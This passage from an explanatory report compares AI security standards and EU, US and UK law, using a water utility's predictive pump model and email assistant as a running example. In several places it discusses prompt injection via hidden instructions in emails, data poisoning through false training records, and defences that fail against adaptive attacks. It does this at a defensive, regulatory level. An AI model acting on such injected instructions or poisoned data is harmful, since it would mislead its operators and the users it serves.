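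The provisions apply to different roles, and one organisation can have several. The water company trains and runs its own pump model, so it has to meet the requirements for both developers and operators. For the email assistant's language model, the outside provider is the developer. The company has to assess that provider before choosing it and should make sure the provider follows the standard.

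Some provisions apply conventional security practices to AI. Permissions on other systems must be "only provided as required for functionality", which is the principle of least privilege. Developers must also release "cryptographic hashes for model components" they pass on, so recipients can verify the components' authenticity.

The provision on updates shows where the conventional approach is no longer enough. Developers must provide security updates "where possible" and have contingency plans for when they cannot. If a developer cannot resolve a threat, it must tell the operator, who must tell the users. For example, the provider of the language model would have to warn the water company that hidden instructions may mislead the model, and the company would have to warn the employees who check the drafts. ETSI accepts that even then "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems".

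Other provisions have no close equivalent for ordinary software:

- Developers must manage the risk from abilities that a system does not need. If the email assistant only has to read text, a model that also reads images gives attackers another place to hide instructions.
- Training data that is not public may be present only in the environments for training and development.
- Developers must record where public training data came from and how they used it, because they are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all".
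- Anyone who plans to use a released model must run its evaluations again.

EN 304 223 comes closest of the newer documents to the umbrella standard that DIN and DKE wanted, because it combines conventional and AI-specific measures. Most of its principles begin with references to other publications, including ISO/IEC 27001 and guides from NIST and national security agencies. These references are suggestions for further reading, and an organisation can conform to the standard without following any of them. ETSI's advice on checking conformity is in a separate document, TS 104 216.

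### A European draft only for what is new

CEN-CENELEC's draft *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (prEN 18282, 2026) takes the opposite approach and leaves conventional security to other standards. It is mainly for high-risk systems under the EU AI Act and is meant to support the Act's article on cybersecurity. Work began in October 2024, according to DIN's project page of the same name. The draft went out for enquiry in May 2026, when national standards bodies comment on it. It can still change and cannot yet be called a European Standard.

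The draft has five threat classes. Data poisoning targets the training data, and model poisoning the pretrained parts that go into training. Evasion uses manipulated inputs, while confidentiality attacks extract information about the model or its data. The fifth class is flaws in the model itself. For each class the draft has measures to prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. If a contractor entered false repair records for the water company's pumps, the five could look like this:

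- *Prevent:* compare each record with the invoices for spare parts before training.
- *Detect:* train a second model without that contractor's records and compare the scores.
- *Respond:* go back to the last pump model trained before the false records.
- *Resolve:* delete the false records and retrain.
- *Control:* open a work order whenever vibration exceeds the manufacturer's limit, whatever the model's score.

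CEN-CENELEC uses "control" for measures that limit the consequences of an attack and keep the system running at an acceptable risk. In NIST's catalogue, the word covers every kind of security measure. In this example, control in CEN-CENELEC's sense is the only one of the five that helps if nobody ever notices the false records.

The scheme suits the pump model better than the email assistant. The draft defines both direct and indirect prompt injection, but it covers threats to generative AI in a separate clause of about a page, which does not include the five kinds of measures. A supplier may replace a technique that is not "reasonably attainable" with another measure if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. Suppliers may need this exception often for prompt injection, because no known technique is guaranteed to prevent it.

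ISO/IEC 27090 is the international counterpart, a guide to security threats against AI systems in the same family as ISO/IEC 27001. In 2020, DIN and DKE proposed either adding to the family's guide on risk assessment or creating a separate AI standard, as ISO/IEC 27090 does. CEN-CENELEC took its definition of data poisoning from ISO/IEC 27090, with small changes, and cited the guide in May 2026 as a Draft International Standard. Common definitions help a supplier use one threat analysis inside and outside Europe. However, the guide only gives advice, so companies cannot be certified against it as they can against ISO/IEC 27001.

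### NIST's profile and overlays

NIST is adapting two documents that many organisations already use. The first is its Cybersecurity Framework, a list of results that a security programme should achieve, such as knowing which assets exist or being able to recover from an attack. The Cyber AI Profile explains what these results mean for securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and protecting against attackers who use AI.

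The second is SP 800-53, for which NIST is writing overlays. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system by selecting controls, adding instructions and filling in blanks. Control AC-7, for example, limits the number of failed logins within a given period, and an overlay can set the number and the period that each organisation would otherwise have to choose. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists four planned overlays for assistants, predictive models, single agents and groups of agents, and a fifth for AI developers.

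In September, the White House order *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, as Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. NIST therefore renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS on 20 October. The water company's pump model is now an example of "predictive SI", but neither the model nor the planned controls have changed. NIST left its earlier publications as they were, so anyone looking for the project's documents has to search for both names.

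Only one of the five newer documents is finished:

| Document | Approach | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Combines conventional and AI-specific measures | In force since December 2025, with national adoption due by September 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Separate standard for AI-specific threats | Draft, in enquiry from May 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Separate guide within an existing family | Draft International Standard in May 2026 |
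| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Extends the Cybersecurity Framework | Preliminary draft, with NIST reviewing comments |
| NIST overlays | Extend SP 800-53 | Concept paper of August 2025 and an outline for predictive AI of January 2026, with no full public draft by 20 October 2026 |

A company that needs a complete text today can use EN 304 223 together with the catalogue it already follows. It can use the drafts as checklists, but any contract that cites a draft should name the version.

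### Extending old catalogues or writing new standards

Most of the attacks described so far used stolen credentials, missing logins, tampered packages or programming errors. The existing security catalogues cover all of these, which is one reason to extend them to AI rather than write a separate standard. Companies also have staff and auditors who know these catalogues. A separate AI standard would add to the number of documents, which DIN and DKE already saw in 2020 as a cause of inconsistent security.

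Extending existing standards to AI is slow. In January 2022, DIN began a two-year project to find out which of Germany's more than 30,000 standards are relevant to AI and which of those need revising. The task was so large that the project included building an AI tool to help with it. Applying existing categories to AI can also hide new problems. If a water company treats retraining a model as "patching", its staff may test only the flaw they meant to fix and miss other changes in the model's behavior.

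A separate standard lets specialists describe measures that no older catalogue contains, such as training one model with a contractor's data and another without it. They can also revise the standard when attacks change, without reopening a catalogue that thousands of organisations rely on. A law on AI can refer to such a standard directly.

A supplier could carry out every measure in prEN 18282 and still run a model server without a login, because the draft does not cover conventional security. CEN-CENELEC states that conventional requirements still apply, but someone has to check them against another standard. The table compares how three of the documents deal with weaknesses at the water company.

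| Weakness | SP 800-53 without an overlay | ETSI EN 304 223 | prEN 18282 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gateway without a login | Covered | Covered | Outside its scope |
| False repair records | General controls for data integrity | Checks on training data | One of the five threat classes |
| False sensor readings within the normal range | Input checks would miss them | A general duty to withstand attacks | One of the five threat classes |
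| Hidden instructions in an email | Least privilege limits the damage | The same general duty, and limits on permissions | The short clause on generative AI |

For most companies, extension is the better place to start, because attackers are most likely to use the weakness in the first row. A supplier of high-risk systems will also need the detail of a separate standard for the middle two rows. None of the three fully addresses hidden instructions, and new wording alone could not do so.

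The two approaches overlap in practice. NIST's overlays will draw on its separate guide to attacks on machine learning, and CEN-CENELEC recommends in an annex that companies include AI in their existing security management. For the water company, it matters more that one person compares the documents and looks for weaknesses none of them covers.

### "Appropriate" measures without thresholds

Security standards are often criticised for demanding "appropriate" measures without saying how much is enough, and the text of EN 304 223 partly supports this criticism. None of its 72 provisions contains a time limit, an error rate or any other number to meet. Operators choose their controls based partly on cost and their own "corporate risk tolerance", so a company that tolerates more risk can do less and still conform.

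Only five provisions contain "appropriate" or "proportionate", fewer than the complaint suggests, and one of those is about instructions for using the system. Many others need no threshold. For example, whether a developer has published a policy for reporting vulnerabilities is a yes-or-no question. The older standards do not set many numbers either. ISO/IEC 27001 leaves the choice of controls to each organisation's risk assessment, and SP 800-53 has blanks for organisations to fill in.

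The complaint that ETSI's standard lacks numeric limits is strongest where numbers would be easy to set. A standard can require server flaws to be fixed within a certain number of days, whether or not the server runs AI. ETSI may have avoided such limits because its standard has to suit many kinds of organisation, but it could have set different limits for different levels of risk. Operators of industrial plants already vary their requirements by risk, using the target levels in IEC 62443.

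A threshold for a model's resistance to attack is much harder to set. DIN and DKE noted in 2020 that all guarantees offered so far rested on insufficient metrics. If a standard allowed at most 5% of prompt injections to succeed, MetaSecAlign, one of the defences in the adaptive-attack study, would have passed a test with known attacks but failed badly against attacks adapted to it. The limit means little unless the standard also specifies the attacker. Suppliers would also have a reason to train their models on the test.

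CEN-CENELEC has gone further than ETSI here. According to its scope, the draft standard prEN 18282 provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal. The draft has clauses on what testers should assume the attacker knows and on acceptance criteria. The clause on acceptance criteria is less than a page long, which leaves little room for limits that suit every kind of system, so suppliers will probably have to set most of the values themselves.

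Common Criteria certificates suit learned components badly, but the scheme's way of grading attacks is a useful model for AI requirements. Its evaluators grade an attack by the time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment it requires, and a product passes if it resists attackers up to a certain grade. At the highest assurance level of the EU Cybersecurity Act, a product likewise has to withstand state-of-the-art attacks by people with extensive skills and resources. A standard for AI could require that two testers who know the design fail to mislead the model within three days. Passing would not prove that the model is safe, but different suppliers could repeat the test and compare results.

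Until a standard sets such values, the water company has to add its own:

| ETSI's requirement | Can an auditor check it as written? | What the company adds |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities | Yes | Nothing |
| Keep non-public training data in the training and development environments | Yes | Nothing |
| Deliver security updates | Only whether they arrive | A fix, block or disconnection within 24 hours for anything that outsiders can reach |
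| Put "proportionate" protections around confidential training data and weights | No | A list of the people and programs with access, which a manager approves every three months |
| Withstand adversarial attacks | No | A three-day attack by a tester who knows the design, with every success on record |

Another utility could choose 30 days instead of 24 hours, or a tester who knows nothing about the design, and still claim to follow the same standard. A customer comparing two suppliers therefore needs to see the values each chose as well as its claim to conform.

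## What the law requires of suppliers and operators

The law now requires some of the protections found in voluntary standards. If the water company is in the European Union, the AI Act regulates its AI systems according to their risk, the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers the hardware and software it buys, and the NIS2 directive covers the company itself as an operator of an important service.

### The AI Act's cybersecurity duty

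The AI Act is strictest with high-risk systems, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity. Article 15(5), which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires these systems to resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Security measures must suit the circumstances and the risks and, where appropriate, address the five threat classes that prEN 18282 adopts, which include data poisoning and evasion.

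The duty covers prompt injection, although the article does not name it, because a hidden instruction is an outsider's attempt to alter a system's outputs. Suppliers do not have to make the model immune. Under Recital 76 of the Act, they should also consider the surrounding IT infrastructure, so they can rely partly on software that limits what a manipulated model can access. If no combination of measures reduces the risk enough, the supplier is not allowed to sell the system for that use.

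The duty falls on the provider, the Act's term for whoever develops an AI system and sells it or puts it into service under their own name. A deployer is whoever uses the system. The water company is both because it built its pump model for its own use. A provider that breaks the rules for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

### Which dates apply now

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed the high-risk rules because standards and national authorities were not ready. Many older guides give the original start date of August 2026.

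| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the AI Act, but not the high-risk rules |
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting duties under the CRA |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act rules for high-risk uses on the Act's own list, such as water supply |
| 11 December 2027 | The rest of the CRA |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

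A high-risk system already in service when the requirements take effect is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. If it is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which could affect a city-owned utility. The amendment does not specify whether retraining counts as a change of design. Retraining the pump model on three more months of records probably does not count, but letting the model stop pumps probably does.

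### When one company's model is part of another's system

A deployer takes on a provider's duties under Article 25 if it puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system, substantially modifies such a system, or gives another AI system a high-risk purpose (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). If the water company adapted a general office assistant to control its pumps, it would become the provider of a high-risk system.

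Under the amended article, the original provider must then hand over enough technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. But it does not have to do any of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The water company should read the terms of use first, because it could end up with all of a provider's duties and no right to the information it needs to meet them.

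Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a model, tool or service for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Since the amendment, breaching these duties to cooperate and to sign an agreement can lead to fines. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The company could therefore demand an agreement from a firm that sold it the pretrained vibration model, but not from volunteers who published one for free.

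### The Cyber Resilience Act

The CRA applies to almost any software or connected device sold in the EU, with or without AI. *CRA and EU AI Act*, a summary by the certification company Nemko Digital, divides the CRA's requirements into those for products and those for manufacturers. Products must have secure default settings, protection against known vulnerabilities, logging, and protected data and communications. Manufacturers must have a process for handling vulnerabilities, disclosing them in coordination with others, and delivering security updates, and they must keep a software bill of materials.

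A manufacturer is also responsible for third-party components, including free, open-source packages, and must exercise due diligence so that they do not compromise the product. A firm that sold an email assistant built on LiteLLM, for example, could not blame LiteLLM's volunteers for a flaw the firm should have noticed. The firm would also have to report any flaw it found in a component to that component's maintainers.

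Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. An early warning is due within 24 hours of the manufacturer becoming aware of the event, according to TechInformed's *Manufacturers face 24-hour EU cyber reporting deadline from September*. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours. The final report on a vulnerability is due 14 days after a fix is available, and the final report on an incident is due a month after the fuller notification. These deadlines do not apply to a flaw that only a researcher acting in good faith has exploited.

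The European Commission published over 80 pages of guidance on the CRA in July 2026. The guidance is not binding, but Jones Day expects the authorities to consult it (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). The Commission may also issue separate guidance on how the CRA interacts with the AI Act and with DORA, the EU's law on IT risk in finance (Product Compliance Institute, *Draft Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

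### Where the two acts diverge

Under Article 12 of the CRA, a high-risk AI system that meets the CRA's requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity duty, so the manufacturer does not have to prove the same thing twice. The 2026 amendment repeats this rule in the AI Act.

To use Article 12 of the CRA, a manufacturer must meet both parts of the CRA's requirements and show in its declaration of conformity that the product reaches the level of protection that Article 15 of the AI Act demands. The European Commission's *Recital 77* explains that the manufacturer's risk assessment should therefore consider attempts to alter the AI system's behaviour, such as data poisoning. A supplier that assessed only logins, encryption and updates could not use Article 12. Some summaries, including Nemko Digital's, omit the condition about the declaration.

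Even a complete declaration covers only cybersecurity. Article 15 also requires accuracy and robustness, and Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that these remain under the AI Act. A pump model that misses failures because the pumps have aged could satisfy the CRA and still violate the AI Act. By default, the supplier also has its product assessed under the AI Act's procedure, but the CRA's own procedure still applies to the cybersecurity of some especially important products.

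The CRA covers only products on the market, while the AI Act also covers systems that a company builds for itself. The water company therefore cannot use Article 12 for its pump model and would have to prove compliance with Article 15 directly. A language model that customers only rent over the internet usually falls outside the CRA too, unless it is part of a product from the same manufacturer.

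### What a harmonised standard changes

A company that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, so an authority that doubts its compliance has to show what is wrong. Without such a standard, the company has to demonstrate compliance itself. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for supplying AI Act standards, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

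EN 18286 took effect as the first harmonised standard for the AI Act on 14 October 2026 (Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). It covers a provider's quality management, so following it gives no presumption of conformity with the Act's cybersecurity requirements. The standard intended to give that presumption, prEN 18282, was still in development that month.

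Until the harmonised standard is ready, a company can organise its evidence by ETSI EN 304 223 and ISO/IEC 27001. An authority may find that evidence convincing but does not have to. The Commission can also adopt "common specifications", which give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. Even without a standard, the provider of a high-risk system in water supply does not have to hire an outside assessor, because the Act lets it assess the system itself.

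### What NIS2 and DORA add for operators

NIS2 applies to most drinking-water suppliers with at least 50 employees, whether or not they use AI. It requires them to manage risks, handle incidents, keep backups, control access and check the security of their direct suppliers. Senior managers must approve these measures and can be liable for failures. NIS2 is a directive, so the details depend on national law.

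This makes NIS2 the broadest of the three laws for the water company. It covers the gateway, the customer database and the pumping stations even if neither AI component is high-risk. But it hardly mentions AI, so the company has to include poisoned repair records and hidden instructions in its risk assessment on its own initiative.

Banks and insurers follow DORA instead, which has applied since January 2025. It requires a register of all IT service contracts and prescribes terms for them, such as rights to information and a way to end the contract safely. For critical functions, a bank also needs audit rights and an exit plan. A bank that uses a hosted language model for payments would therefore need a plan for continuing without that provider. The largest institutions must also have testers simulate a realistic attack on their live systems at least every three years.

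### The United States and the United Kingdom

The United States has no general law on the security of AI components and relies more on procurement. The defence authorisation act for 2026, signed in December 2025, directed the Defense Department to write a security policy for its AI systems that addresses threats such as model tampering and prompt injection. It also directed the department to develop security requirements for its AI suppliers and include them in contracts. A supplier that sells only to water companies would not have to meet these requirements. The main frontier AI bills in Congress concern the developers of the most capable models, and none had become law by early December 2026.

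American water suppliers that serve more than 3,300 people must assess risks to their systems, including electronic systems, every five years. A 2022 law on critical infrastructure sets deadlines of 72 hours for reporting incidents and 24 hours for reporting ransom payments, but the duty to report depends on a final rule from CISA.

The UK's code of practice for AI security, published in January 2025, is voluntary. Its 13 principles became the basis of ETSI's standard EN 304 223, so a British supplier that follows the code already does much of what the standard requires. Binding duties come from the UK's network security regulations of 2018, which cover large water suppliers. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, extends these regulations to data centres and to companies that manage other companies' IT. Like NIS2, the bill regulates organisations rather than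 AI models, and it requires a first incident report within 24 hours and a full one within 72 hours.

### When the pump model is high-risk

According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the Commission's draft guidelines set three conditions for an AI system in water supply to be high-risk. The system must be intended as a safety component, its use must concern the management and operation of the supply, and the authorities must have designated the operator as a "critical entity". The same model could therefore be high-risk at a designated utility but not at one without that designation.

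If the water company has this designation, the classification depends on whether the model is a safety component. Since the July amendment, a component can qualify either because it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or because of the consequences of its failure. Systems used only to optimise performance do not qualify, unless a malfunction would endanger health and safety.

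The draft seems to support classifying maintenance tools as either high-risk or not high-risk. It counts detecting maintenance needs as a safety function if neglecting those needs could directly compromise the infrastructure. Yet the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, classifies a predictive maintenance tool for gas pipelines as not high-risk because the existing safety systems work independently of it. The same page classifies an AI pressure sensor for drinking water as high-risk. The examples suggest asking what would still prevent harm if the model failed.

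| Use of the pump model | Likely classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Opens work orders, while routine inspections and the fixed vibration limit continue | Not high-risk | Other safeguards work without the model |
| Opens work orders and replaces those safeguards | Probably high-risk | A missed failure could go unnoticed until the pressure drops |
| Stops pumps automatically | Probably high-risk | False outputs could stop many pumps at once |
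| Sets pump speeds to save electricity | High-risk, unless an independent controller reliably prevents harm | The purpose is efficiency, but an error could burst a pipe |

The company's present design falls in the first row. The company should write down this reasoning and review it before every change, because cancelling the inspections could make the model high-risk without any change to its code. The company would then need a risk management process, technical documentation and human oversight, and would have to keep the model's logs for at least six months.

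### What the email assistant has to comply with

Answering questions about bills is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. However, the Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, notes in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the 2026 amendment did not postpone this duty. An employee reads and sends every reply, so customers arguably do not interact with the assistant directly. They would if the company let it answer on its own.

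Providers must also mark generated text in a machine-readable way, with exceptions such as tools that only assist with ordinary editing. For systems on the market before August 2026, the deadline was 2 December. The company may count as the assistant's provider because it built the assistant around a rented model, so it should ask the model's supplier how the marking works. It must also support AI training for the employees who check the drafts.

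The operator's main security duties for the assistant come from NIS2 and from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies because the assistant handles customers' personal data. The GDPR requires the operator to have appropriate security and a contract with the model's supplier that governs how the supplier processes the data.

### Who reports a breach, and by when

One attack can trigger several reports, each from a different organisation or to a different authority.

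| Event | Who reports | Deadline after becoming aware |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers exploit a flaw in the gateway software | The software's manufacturer, under the CRA | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a final report |
| An attack severely disrupts the water supply or the company's operations | The water company, under NIS2 | 24 hours, then 72 hours, with a final report a month later |
| The assistant reveals customers' data | The water company, under the GDPR | 72 hours, unless a risk to the customers is unlikely |
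| A high-risk pump model causes a serious and irreversible disruption of the supply | The model's provider, under the AI Act | 2 days, once the high-risk rules apply |

In November 2025, the Commission proposed extending the GDPR deadline to 96 hours. A provider that already has equivalent reporting duties, which could include those under NIS2, may not have to report under the AI Act. DORA requires banks to send a first notification within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it.

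Suppose the water company discovers at 9 a.m. on a Monday that an intruder has used a gateway flaw to copy customer records and shut down its billing. If the incident is significant under NIS2, the early warning is due by 9 a.m. on Tuesday. The fuller notification and the GDPR report are due by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If the breach puts customers at high risk, the company must inform them without undue delay. The gateway's manufacturer has its own 24-hour reporting deadline, which starts when it learns of the attack, perhaps from the water company.

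The CRA's deadlines were already in force when LiteLLM discovered its malicious release in October 2026. If LiteLLM counts as the manufacturer of a product on the EU market, it had to send an early warning within a day. The attacker was using stolen credentials within hours, so customers needed to hear sooner than the official report. The water company should require its suppliers by contract to alert it directly, within a few hours and at any time of day.
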